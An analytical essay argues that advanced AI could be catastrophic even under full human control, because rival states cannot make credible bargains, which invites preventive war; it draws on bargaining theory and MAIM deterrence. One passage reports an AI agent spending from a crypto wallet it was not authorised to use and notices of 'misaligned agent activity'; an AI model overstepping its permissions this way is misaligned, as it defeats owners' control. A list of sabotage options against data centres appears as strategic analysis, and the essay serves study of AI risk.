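# Could divided human governance make controllable AI catastrophic? The argument from coordination failure

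## The argument stated, and how it differs from fear of losing control

The argument from coordination failure holds that advanced AI could be catastrophic even if every powerful system does what its owners want and stops when told to. The owners would still be rival governments and companies, with no authority above them to settle their disputes or enforce their promises. According to the argument, that is enough for a major war, and perhaps for the collapse of civilisation. Most public alarm about advanced AI instead concerns systems that escape human control and pursue their own goals.

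In an invented case, two states, A and B, each have nuclear weapons and advanced AI that perfectly obeys its own government. A uses its AI to analyse satellite and sonar data, and every month it gets better at finding B's missile submarines. A's leaders have no plan to attack. B's military analysts, helped by their own obedient AI, work out that within about a year A could probably destroy B's nuclear forces in a single strike. B asks A to stop. A sincerely promises never to use the advantage. But B cannot see inside A's data centres, no court could punish A if its next government broke the promise, and in a year B will be too weak to punish A itself. So B bombs the data centres while it still can, A retaliates, and the conflict becomes nuclear.

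Nothing in this story malfunctions, and nobody in it is trying to conquer the world. Both governments would have preferred a treaty limiting the submarine tracking if they could have trusted one. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) list preventive war (war begun to stop an expected shift in power) among five catastrophic risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. They find preventive war especially plausible where the side that is pulling ahead will not or cannot credibly promise to refrain from domination.

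### The premises

Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. AI stays under the control of the people who hold it.
2. The holders are rivals, and no common authority stands over them.
3. AI increases the holders' power to do harm, and it shifts power between them fast.
4. Under those conditions the holders cannot reliably make or keep the bargains that they would all prefer.
5. The failure can reach catastrophic scale.

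The conclusion is that solving the control problem would not by itself make advanced AI safe. The five premises support only the claim that the war could happen. They don't give a probability, so a person can accept all of them and still think the war unlikely.

Fragmentation here means the division of authority over AI among states and firms that no higher body can bind. It is less severe between companies in the same country, even bitter rivals, because one legislature can regulate them all. States have no equivalent. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) point out in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that even if somebody designed an ideal scheme of regulation, countries would lack an overarching legitimate authority to help put it into effect.

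In a coordination failure, the parties cannot make or trust an agreement, so they end up with an outcome that all of them like less than another that was available. The argument is about disasters of this kind. If one party wanted to conquer another and did so at little loss to itself, the result would be terrible for the conquered party, but it would not be a coordination failure, because the conqueror would have got what it wanted.

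Most of the disagreement is over the premises about fast-shifting power and failed bargains. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) surveys both. On power, it reports the worry that AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers or stop every incoming missile. It also reports the doubts of the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that countermeasures could defeat such schemes and that even a superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would struggle to get round them. If Fearon is right, A never gets the power that frightened B. But B acts on what it believes about A, and a mistaken fear of a first strike can still make a state quick to attack.

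The same paper gives some reasons for hope about bargains between states. AI might help to monitor arms control agreements, reduce wars that start from misperception, and let states make binding commitments. But the paper also argues that nobody can count AI the way inspectors count planes or missiles, and that measurements of what it can do are poor, so two governments could look at the same evidence and each decide that it was ahead.

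### What "controllable" means here

An AI is controllable if it does what the people who hold it intend and they can correct or stop it, whatever their aims. Such an AI can obey its owner without benefiting humanity. A perfectly controllable system would carry out a tyrant's orders, and it would also carry out whatever a decent government decided to do when frightened.

The field's usual word, "aligned", blurs this distinction. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call a system aligned if it acts as its users or designers intend, which is close to the sense of "controllable" used here. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, writes of systems "not fully aligned with human values", which is a much higher standard. It is nearly a truism that AI aligned in Dafoe's sense would be safe, but the coordination argument is that AI aligned in the narrower sense could still be unsafe.

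In *If we solve alignment do we die anyway*, an August 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, Seth Herd gave two reasons to expect developers to build AI that follows instructions rather than AI that serves everybody's values. The first is that instruction-following AI looks easier to build and lets people correct mistakes along the way. The second is that the people who run AI projects somewhat prefer their own values to the average of humanity's, so they have a motive to choose obedient AI even if the technical case for it is weak.

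Some of Herd's readers objected. One replied that if instruction-following were truly solved, an owner could just tell the machine to do the right thing. Another pointed out that every major player would have superhuman advice, and a competent adviser would warn them if an order would lead to disaster. Both replies have some merit, but even if B's advisers had described the coming war in perfect detail, B would have been no better able to trust A. And each government would have to order its machine to do the right thing, and its rival would have to believe that it had. Good advice helps most if it includes some way of making promises believable, so the dispute still depends on whether rivals can make bargains that hold.

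The premise that AI stays under control is hypothetical, and in 2026 it is not true of the best systems. *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity" by 26 September. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes a research model that paid test fees from a wallet it was not authorised to use. In a November lecture in Toronto, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (quoted in Wells, *Driverless*, 2026).

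The argument assumes that humans can control AI so that it can examine the danger from rivalry between states separately from the danger of losing control. If control failed, the danger from rivalry would remain, since states that sometimes lose control of their weapons have, if anything, less reason to trust each other.

Control and outcome are separate questions, and crossing them gives four possibilities:

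| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Control kept** | The holders settle their disputes, and obedient AI brings growth and helps to monitor treaties | The holders fight one another, or one of them uses obedient AI to dominate everyone else |
| **Control lost** | An AI that nobody can stop happens to treat people well | An AI that nobody can stop disempowers or kills people |

When technical safety research succeeds, it moves the world from the lower row to the upper one. Which column the world ends up in then depends on what the holders do to each other. People have taken the lower left cell seriously, though it looks odd. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, counted a friendly superintelligent machine, too powerful for anyone to thwart, among the forms a world order might take.

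Domination by one holder and war between holders belong in the same cell, but they need different remedies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list them separately, as malevolent use of obedient AGI and preventive war. They also describe a danger that starts in the upper row and moves into the lower one. Each AI system does what its user wants, but competition pushes people to rely on AI more and more, until society runs without human feedback and nobody controls the whole.

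### Structural risk, accident and misuse

Structural risk is danger that arises from how a technology changes the situation and incentives of many actors, without an accident or a malicious user. Zwetsloot and Dafoe introduced the idea because analysts were used to sorting AI risks into accidents and misuse. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. Misuse is unethical use by people, most clearly when it is malicious, such as faking video for political disruption or turning a drone into a bomb. Loss of control is the most extreme kind of accident, in which a system does something nobody intended and then nobody can stop it.

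Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that the categories of accident and misuse both direct attention to the last step before the harm. Their example is the European railways before the First World War. On one well-known interpretation, the interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to turn largely defensive decisions into a general war. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered. But the railways worked as designed and nobody misused them, so if they did contribute to the war, neither category describes how.

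Their example for AI is the mechanism behind the story of A and B. Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a first strike. Better data collection and processing could let one state track missiles, submarines and command systems that used to be safe. Other states, including those with purely defensive aims, would then feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis. AI would have made the resulting war more likely even if no one used AI on the battlefield. Zwetsloot and Dafoe, writing in 2019, left open how plausible this was.

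They also offer a test, which is to ask whether the danger would fall much if one person in the story behaved differently. If the risk is structural, it mostly wouldn't. They compare this to an avalanche, where the steepness of the slope explains more than whatever set the snow moving. Better engineers in A would change nothing, because nothing malfunctioned. A new president in B would read the same forecast and have the same year to act.

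The test is less precise than it looks. A more trusting president might have waited, and someone did give the order to bomb. The structural label still fits because any president would face that pressure and could give in to it without malice. Most real disasters will involve some incompetence and some ill will as well as the incentives.

Incentives can also cause what looks like a pure accident. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount that engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that over-sensitive braking would make the car look bad beside competitors' vehicles. The company's new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit at the time.

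That pattern, in which rivals skimp on safety and their AI then fails, is the better-known worry about competition in AI. An introduction to AI governance by AI Safety Fundamentals is typical. It treats governance as a coordination problem, but the central harm it describes comes from somebody deploying unsafe or misaligned AI. The argument here also starts from rivalry, but it does not require the AI to fail.

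The difference affects which remedies would help. Better testing of A's submarine-tracking system would have improved only its tracking. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a model of a war that grows out of an AI race. In the model, the race raises tension between countries, almost any event can then set off the fighting, and the useful precautions lie more in managing relations between states than in how anyone builds or deploys AI.

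The coordination argument concerns the dangers that would remain if humans could control AI. It does not imply that loss of control is the lesser danger. Rendall and colleagues name three dangers of an AI race: a rival may overtake you, the race may trigger a war, and humanity may lose control of AI. They treat war as a familiar danger in a new form and loss of control as a new danger, and they call any analysis that ignores loss of control "drastically incomplete". That criticism would apply to the coordination argument if it were meant as a survey of everything that could go wrong with AI.

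### How bad an outcome the argument claims

Writers who make versions of this argument predict very different disasters. Here, "catastrophe" means harm on the scale of a nuclear war or worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define it as at least 100 million deaths, or something of comparable moral weight. In a 2022 survey of AI researchers, more than a third of respondents thought AI could trigger a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, according to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025). The wording quoted there doesn't distinguish obedient AI from disobedient AI, so the result isn't evidence for the coordination argument in particular.

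Civilisational collapse goes further than catastrophe. In a collapse, states, economies and technical knowledge break down over most of the world, and the survivors may or may not rebuild. Extinction goes further still. A war can be a catastrophe without causing either. In *Control of Atomic Bomb*, which the New Zealand Herald reprinted in October 1945, Einstein supposed that an atomic war might kill two-thirds of humanity, but he believed that enough thinking people and books would remain to restore civilisation.

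Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in a 2002 article. The philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 definition covers both extinction and collapse without recovery. A great-power war need not be either. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) explain in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that such a war is the standard example of a "risk factor", something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, for instance by pushing the combatants to develop or use worse weapons.

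The most modest version of the argument, which Dafoe makes, claims only that divided governance could lead to great-power war. Dafoe applies the phrase "human extinction or other permanent loss in value" to misaligned AI but not to great-power war. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, similarly distinguishes misalignment from other large-scale AI risks, which it says may bring unprecedented catastrophes that humanity can probably survive.

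Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also list irrecoverable collapse, but as the result of many successive disruptions that wear societies down until they fail together. Herd makes the strongest claim. As more people come to hold AI that can improve itself, Herd expects that somebody will eventually order a surprise attack, by means ranging from triggering nuclear launches to diverting asteroids. After discussion with readers, Herd softened this a little and came to think that humanity could survive a handful of superintelligences under a few governments, though not indefinitely.

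These versions differ greatly in how much they assume. The catastrophic war version needs almost no further assumption about scale, because the warheads already exist and AI only has to make their use more likely. The extinction version assumes new weapons, and also that attack beats defence by a wide margin and continues to do so. Evidence that AI could lead to a catastrophic war shouldn't count as evidence that it could lead to extinction.

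### Where the idea comes from

The argument is older than AI. On 18 August 1945, twelve days after Hiroshima, the American magazine The Nation ran an editorial titled "Atom Bomb: One World or None". The United States, Britain and Canada meant to keep the secret of the bomb and act as its trustees. *Atom Bomb* (1945) asked, "Who but ourselves is going to trust us with such fantastic power?" It argued that every country shut out of the secret would hurry to get its own bomb, and that only a world government with final control over atomic energy could prevent the competition.

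Einstein made the same case that autumn, writing that the bomb "has not created a new problem". He argued that wars were inevitable as long as great powers were sovereign, and that the bomb had only made them more destructive. Einstein wanted the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to hand all their military strength to a world government. He admitted that he feared its tyranny but feared another war more. Common Dreams' *Oppenheimer and World Government* recounts that in June 1946 Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the bomb, agreed in print that there could be no permanent peace without world government. The Federation of American Scientists gathered essays by Einstein, Oppenheimer, Niels Bohr and others into a one-dollar paperback, *One World or None*, and sold a hundred thousand copies.

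These writers already had a version of the whole argument, with the bomb in place of AI. A bomb has no aims and is about as controllable as a technology gets, and none of them feared that it would disobey.

Their record should worry anyone who repeats their argument. Eighty-one years later, no two great powers have fought a nuclear war, and there is no world government. Ivan Oelrich, introducing the book's reissue in the Federation of American Scientists' *Revisiting One World or None* (2007), called its title "quaintly anachronistic" and thought world government unnecessary for dealing with nuclear dangers. He thought the contributors had missed the coming division of the world into two blocs and underrated how firmly deterrence would hold between them. They had pictured several wary nuclear powers with shifting alliances, which Oelrich thought the world of 2007 was coming to resemble. Einstein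 had declined to say when the war would come, so the forecast has not strictly failed, but the missing date is a weakness because it means the forecast can't fail.

Bostrom applied the idea beyond nuclear weapons. A singleton, a term Bostrom first used in 2002, is a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the highest level can prevent threats to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or even a moral code that everyone enforced on everyone else. Any of these could solve global coordination problems. Bostrom put dangerous arms races first among the problems that may have no solution without a singleton, but also warned that a singleton that goes bad would take the whole civilisation with it.

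Dafoe's research agenda, which the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford published in August 2018, gave the argument its place in the study of AI. Dafoe names four sources of catastrophic risk: lasting totalitarianism, great-power war, AI out of line with human values, and a slow erosion of values as competitors give up what they care about to keep up. The war risk does not depend on a machine disobeying. First-strike advantages, power shifts or new weapons could tempt a state into preventive war, and crises could escalate faster than people can manage. Dafoe was also more hopeful than the writers of 1945, and thought the right institutions could radically reduce all four risks and plausibly eliminate them. The agenda considers norms, agreements and treaties well short of a world state.

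The step from sovereignty to war needs explaining, though Einstein had treated it as obvious. War harms both sides, and rivals who foresee the harm have good reason to settle beforehand, so anyone who claims they cannot reliably do so must explain why.

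## Why rivals who would both gain from peace can still fight

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared. If two states fight for a year and then split a province down the middle, both would have done better to split it that way at the start. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) called this the central puzzle about war and complained that most explanations never address it.

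The absence of a ruler above states doesn't by itself explain why they fight. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz wrote that "war occurs because there is nothing to prevent it", but states are also free to reach a settlement, which would be less destructive than war.

### The deals that beat fighting

Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 1. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and the war costs them c(A) and c(B) in the same units. Fighting is then worth p − c(A) to A, so A prefers any deal that gives it more than that. Fighting is worth 1 − p − c(B) to B, so B prefers any deal that leaves A with less than p + c(B). Every division that gives A a share between p − c(A) and p + c(B) is better than war for both of them. The more a war would cost, the wider this range is.

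In Fearon's numerical example, two players have $100 to divide. Each can pay $20 to fight for all of it, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $50 minus $20, or $30, so both players gain from any split between $31/$69 and $69/$31. Peaceful deals also exist when one player is stronger. If player A would win four times out of five, fighting would be worth $60 to A and nothing to B. Both players would prefer any deal that gave A between $60 and $100, though B would get a worse deal because it is weaker.

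The result assumes that the stakes are finely divisible and that leaders do not enjoy gambling, meaning that they would take half the stakes over a coin toss for all of them. Fearon thought few leaders had enjoyed gambling in this sense, with Hitler a possible example. Under these assumptions, rational states fight only if something stops them from finding a deal in the range or from trusting it.

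### Secrets and bluffs

Rivals may fight because they disagree about who would win. If both players in the $100 example are certain of victory, each values fighting at $80, and no division of $100 gives them both $80. Rational governments with the same evidence should agree on the odds, so if they disagree, one side must know something the other doesn't.

Rivals could tell each other how determined they are, but according to Fearon, each also wants a good deal and so has a reason to lie. A state that would back down gains by sounding determined. If talking carries no penalty, every kind of state will make whichever announcement gets the smallest demand from its rival, so the rival learns nothing from it.

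In July 1914 Germany's leaders needed to know whether Russia would fight for Serbia. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true but had little effect, because the German secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A threat becomes believable when a bluffer wouldn't dare to make it. Mobilising an army is such a threat, but it is believable because it creates a real risk of war.

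Strength can be as hard to reveal as determination. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders believed they could almost certainly beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. If the Russians had believed this, they might have compromised. But they had no reason to take Japan's word for it, and Japan would have ruined its plan of attack by revealing it.

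### Promises that the stronger side will not keep

Even without secrets, two states can fail to make peace if one cannot credibly promise not to use the power it will have later. This is called a commitment problem. It was B's difficulty in the submarine story, and a small calculation shows how it works.

Two rivals, A and B, divide a pie worth 1 today and another worth 1 tomorrow. The winner of a war today would get both pies, but fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. B would win a war today with probability 0.6, but a war tomorrow with probability only 0.1.

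If B fights today, it expects 0.6 of a total worth 2, minus 0.1, which is 1.1. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most the whole pie today, worth 1. Tomorrow A will make the demands. Fighting would then be worth 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 to B, so A can offer B nothing and B will have to accept. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 to B and war is worth 1.1, so B attacks.

War leaves both sides worse off. If B got 0.6 of the pie each day, B would end up with 1.2 and A with 0.8, whereas war gives B 1.1 and A 0.7. A would accept that deal today, but tomorrow A would have no reason to hand over B's share, and B knows this. The war is a coordination failure in the strict sense, and neither side has made a mistake.

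The size of the decline decides whether peace is possible:

| B's chance of winning tomorrow | Value to B of war today | Most that B can get from peace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (no decline) | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

Uncertainty about the decline can make peace more likely. Suppose B's chance falls to 0.1 only with probability q, and otherwise stays at 0.6. Peace is then worth up to 1 + 0.5(1 − q), and war is the better choice only if q is above 0.8. A government that puts the chance of being overtaken at 50% should wait. If a much better forecast then raises that estimate to 95%, it should attack. Better intelligence usually makes war less likely when the problem is bluffing, but here it could cause one.

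High costs also make peace more likely. In the example, war today is worthwhile for B only if it costs B less than 0.2. A nuclear war would cost far more, so B would not choose one outright, but it might choose a limited strike that could escalate. Suppose that a nuclear war would cost B 2, as much as both pies together, and that the strike would otherwise cost nothing. A one-in-twenty chance of escalation then has an expected cost of 0.1, the figure in the example, and B would accept any risk below one in ten. The theory therefore explains why a government would gamble on a catastrophic war much more easily than why it would choose one.

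The example depends on A making the demands tomorrow. If the two sides shared equally what they saved by not fighting, B would get 0.1 tomorrow, and peace would exactly tie with war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derived a stricter condition for war, which assumes that the rising state can promise its rival everything above what it could win for itself by fighting. A could then leave B up to 0.2 tomorrow, and B would keep the peace. But this works only if the new balance of power is short-lived. If it lasts for two days instead of one, war today is worth 1.7 to B and peace is worth at most 1.3, even under Powell's assumption.

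Powell's general result is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more, in a single period, than the two sides would together lose by fighting. The speed of the shift therefore matters as well as its size, because if A's rise is spread over many periods, A can appease B with a series of small concessions.

Fearon points out that B may start a preventive war because it fears the peace it will have to accept when A is stronger, even if it doesn't expect A to attack. In 1914 Austrian and German leaders worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans, where its support for the Slavs could break up the Austro-Hungarian Empire. Russia could have promised to hold back, but Fearon thinks such a promise was so plainly unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing. The historian A. J. P. Taylor even claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as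 a preventive war.

A rising state has a reason to solve this problem for its rival, since otherwise it would be attacked. It can limit its own growth or give away some sources of its strength. Eighteenth- and nineteenth-century powers sometimes let their rivals take compensating territory for this purpose. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that the United States could lower the danger by convincing its adversaries that it wouldn't use advanced AI to trample them.

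The thing in dispute may itself be a source of power. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Powell describes later work in which Fearon showed that small concessions need not lead to war if each one changes the military balance only slightly. The danger comes from concessions that change it suddenly, such as giving up a mountain pass. Advanced chips could pose the same problem as the islands, because a state that traded them for peace would help its rival bargain harder later.

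The last of Fearon's three explanations is that some stakes can't be divided, such as which prince will sit on a throne. Fearon found this logically sound but rarely convincing, because states can usually add money or another issue to the deal. Powell argued that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem. If war would give A the throne with probability 0.6, the two sides could draw lots with the same odds and avoid the war. Both would be better off, but neither can be sure that the other would accept losing the draw.

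### The fear of being attacked first

A state may also attack because it fears being attacked within hours. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. With no sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone.

The danger depends on how much a state gains by striking first. Suppose again that war costs each side 0.2, and that A wins with probability 0.8 if it attacks and 0.3 if B does. A will refrain from attacking only if peace gives it more than 0.6, but B will refrain only if A gets less than 0.5, so no division satisfies both. Fearon doubted that real states had ever been in quite this position. Even the leaders of 1914, who believed strongly in the advantage of attacking, had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. A smaller advantage still narrows the range of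 deals both sides would accept and makes a bluff or a misjudgement more dangerous. Experience is also less reassuring about a new weapon, because nobody has yet lived in peace with it.

States can get into this position without wanting to threaten anyone. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gave the standard account of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer make others less safe. Britain needed a navy to protect its trade, but the same navy could seize Germany's colonies and shipping, whatever Britain intended. Even leaders who sincerely want peace cannot bind their successors.

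Given all this, Jervis asked, why "are we not all dead?" Part of his answer was that states are much harder to destroy than people. A state that can survive a betrayal can wait to see what its rivals do. The dilemma also eases when defence is easier than attack, and when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. What states believe about these conditions matters as much as the facts. Before 1914 most decision-makers thought that attack had the advantage, so they hurried to move first, but trenches and machine guns in fact favoured defence. Defensive and offensive uses of AI look hard to tell apart, since the same model could find holes in a state's own networks to repair them or in a rival's to break in.

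These fears seem likely to reinforce each other. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) imagines a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think that the householder wants to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar wants to shoot, and so on, until someone fires in self-defence.

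Schelling tested this with a game in which two players can each attack or wait. Mutual peace is worth 1 to each of them, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each player also has some known chance of attacking for no good reason. If that chance is 0.2, waiting is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both wait. If it is 0.8, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. The switch happens at 0.5. Below that, the players' fears don't build on each other at all, because each can see that the chance of an unreasoned attack is too small to make the other attack deliberately.

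Schelling found that calculating players don't reason themselves into war in a step-by-step spiral. The spiral does occur if people shoot out of nerves, since each can see the other getting more nervous. Warning systems can also produce it. A state that fears attack may set its system to miss fewer real attacks, which causes more false alarms. Its rival then faces a greater danger of being attacked by mistake and may adjust its own system in the same way.

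### What a rapid AI takeoff would change

"Takeoff" commonly means a period in which AI automates scientific and technical research, so that technology, including weapons, advances much faster than before. Such a period would affect all of these causes of war.

Commitments would probably weaken most. States often keep agreements because they expect to deal with each other again and to be punished if they cheat. But a state that came out of a takeoff far enough ahead might have no rival able to punish it. Its rivals could foresee this and might even act before the dangerous technology existed, as B did when it bombed the data centres. If the new weapons favoured attack, the leader might also want to strike, to stop weaker rivals from ever building them.

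Secrets would probably become more valuable too. States would hide what their systems could do and what they had learned about which lines of research would work. A government that had found a way into its rival's command network couldn't prove it without showing the rival what to repair. Japan had roughly this difficulty in 1904. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the same bargaining theory to a war between humans and AI systems with their own goals, and also stresses how hard it is to measure what AI can do. That difficulty remains even if every system obeys its owner.

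New disputes might also be hard to settle by compromise. If one state thinks nobody should build very powerful AI and another is determined to build it, there is no obvious middle ground. They might still compromise on a delay or a limit on what the system can do, and AI could help negotiators find such options.

Leaders could also make mistakes, because they would be making decisions about weapons only months old, under great stress and with no similar cases to learn from. But not every mistake leads to war. Rendall and colleagues suggest that policymakers may dismiss the idea of a decisive AI lead as science fiction, which would make them less likely to start a preventive war. Horror of nuclear war may also restrain a leader who has otherwise misjudged the situation, but it would be rash to rely on that.

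Some leaders understand the situation perfectly well but would profit from a war that hurts their country. Powell models a ruling faction that is more likely to stay in power if it fights and wins. As an invented example, suppose the total in dispute is worth 1, and a country would get 0.5 from peace and an average of 0.4 from war, after the damage. The country should choose peace. But if peace leaves the ruler with a 40% chance of staying in office, and victory makes it certain, then a ruler who benefits only while in office values peace at 0.2 and war at 0.4. The rival would have to concede everything in dispute to make peace worth as much to that ruler as war.

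AI could make this problem worse. A dictator who expected to rule through machines would need fewer human supporters and so have less reason to care what they thought of a war. Elected leaders might also come to believe that their future didn't depend on the next election. National pride could lead a country to reject even a deal that would leave everyone safe and rich, for instance because the deal put foreign inspectors inside a national laboratory.

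AI could also reduce the danger through better inspections, better advice, and closer public oversight of leaders. But rivals would have to trust these tools before relying on them, and the technology that frightens them may arrive first. The possible increase in danger is also larger than the possible reduction. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of nuclear war is 10 in 10,000 each year. A tenfold fall would remove 9 in 10,000, while a tenfold rise would add 90 in 10,000. Someone who thought the two changes equally likely should therefore expect the danger to rise on average.

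### When no peace is possible and when nobody finds it

An equilibrium is a set of choices in which neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. Some situations have no peaceful equilibrium, while others have one that the leaders fail to reach. Either can happen in the two-day example.

When B's chance of winning falls to 0.1, there is no peaceful equilibrium as long as A makes the demands. Better diplomacy wouldn't help, because A will have no reason to honour the offer B needs. For peace to be possible, the shift in power has to be smaller or slower, or someone has to be able to enforce the deal.

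When B's chance falls only to 0.3, peace is possible but not easy. B expects 0.2 tomorrow, so it needs at least 0.9 of the pie today to match the 1.1 it could get by fighting. A would be better off conceding this, because it would end up with 0.9 in total, compared with only 0.7 from war. But A's leaders may think that half is fair, or may not understand how frightened B is. If they hold out for an even split, B attacks even though a workable peace was available. In this case, good analysis that reached both governments in time could prevent the war.

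Nobody knows which situation a takeoff would produce. The second has a clearer remedy, which is to make sure leaders understand the position and to prepare possible deals early. Slowing AI down would help with the first if the slower pace lasted. A temporary pause could make things worse if states worked in secret or raced ahead when it ended, because more of the shift in power would then come at once.

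### What the theory leaves out

The basic model treats each state as a single rational person. Fearon did this deliberately, and accepted that irrational leaders and domestic politics also cause wars. Evidence on how governments think casts doubt on the assumption. If a rival refuses to back down, a rational government should sometimes conclude that the rival is stronger than expected, but Fearon didn't know of a single clear case of leaders reasoning this way in a crisis.

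Bluffing explains less about why wars start than its prominence in the literature might suggest. Powell argues that Britain became readier to fight Hitler as it learned more about what he wanted, so uncertainty about his aims was not why it went to war. Powell also describes how the expense of staying armed can motivate war even without a shift in power. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to dictatorship. An endless AI arms race could create the same temptation to fight.

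The theory is also little help in predicting how often war will happen. States always have secrets, and there is never a world government, yet most rivals are at peace most of the time. Fearon conceded this, and thought that even Germany's fear of Russia in 1914 had not caused the war by itself, but had made Berlin more willing to risk one. The theory shows why it matters how far and how fast AI will shift power, and how much damage a war to stop the shift would do, but it provides no estimates of these.

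## War to stop a rival's AI lead, or to keep one's own

Divided control of AI could lead to catastrophe most directly if a state attacked because it expected a rival's lead to leave it defenceless, as in the story of A and B. People who advise governments now discuss such attacks openly. In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, a report by Stokes on how AGI could affect the rivalry between the United States and China. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, reported that Stokes wanted the United States to begin preparing drills and to consider striking Chinese data centres. Stokes seems to have meant this as an extreme option, in case a surprise breakthrough meant China was about to reach AGI first.

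According to *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026), Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, in the first deliberate physical attack on private data centres in military history. Iran's Revolutionary Guard then issued a list of dozens of other American-owned targets. The attack is good evidence that a state at war will treat data centres as targets. But Iran was retaliating in a war that had already begun and wasn't trying to stop anyone from building AGI, so the attack is weak evidence that a state at peace would start a war over data centres.

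### Deterring a bid for dominance with sabotage

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argued that the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. They called the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

Suppose the United States is close to building a superintelligence and China is not. China fears that it will soon be at America's mercy, so it prepares to sabotage the data centres where American companies train their models. American leaders expect that if they tried to build the superintelligence, they would lose the data centres and might end up in a war, so they don't try. China holds back for the same reason, and both countries improve their AI slowly while watching each other. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought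 the world was already approaching this position and that governments should try to make it more stable.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), lists what the saboteur might do, from the mildest step to the most extreme:

1. Cyberattacks on training runs and data centres.
2. Sabotage that nobody can trace, such as paying local criminals to cut fibre-optic cables.
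3. Repeated assassinations of leading AI researchers.
4. Conventional missile strikes on data centres and the power grid.
5. Tactical nuclear strikes on the same targets.
6. Nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics across much of the continent.

Delaney thinks the actions at the top of the list are much more likely than those at the bottom. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds model poisoning (corrupting a rival's AI system) and attacks on the supply of chips. It also suggests that the threat of such actions could be enough to make countries police themselves, without anyone carrying them out.

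Delaney argues that MAIM can restrain the United States only if three things are true. China must expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States builds a superintelligence alone. It must then be willing to attack, and to do enough damage to delay American AI by at least six months. And the United States must back down instead of risking a world war. Delaney puts the probabilities at 70%, 60% and 60%, each assuming the earlier conditions hold, so the probability of all three is about 25%.

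The same figures give about a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down. Not all of those cases would end in war, since American companies might continue their work in better-protected buildings. Still, the United States would stand firm in two out of five cases once China had acted. These figures are one analyst's guesses, and they imply that deterrence would often have to hold after being tested.

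### Why the threat might not hold

AI development has no red line as obvious as the one in nuclear deterrence, where everyone can tell whether a bomb has gone off. A government can add computing power a little at a time, so that no single step seems worth a war. Delaney collects several replies to this and other criticisms, drawing partly on a response by Hendrycks and Khoja. One is that vague threats can still deter. Russia doesn't know which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down a jet, but it would probably send more jets if it knew that none would. Another is that sabotage can itself show where the line is, because China would begin with cyberattacks, giving the United States time to negotiate before anyone fired a missile.

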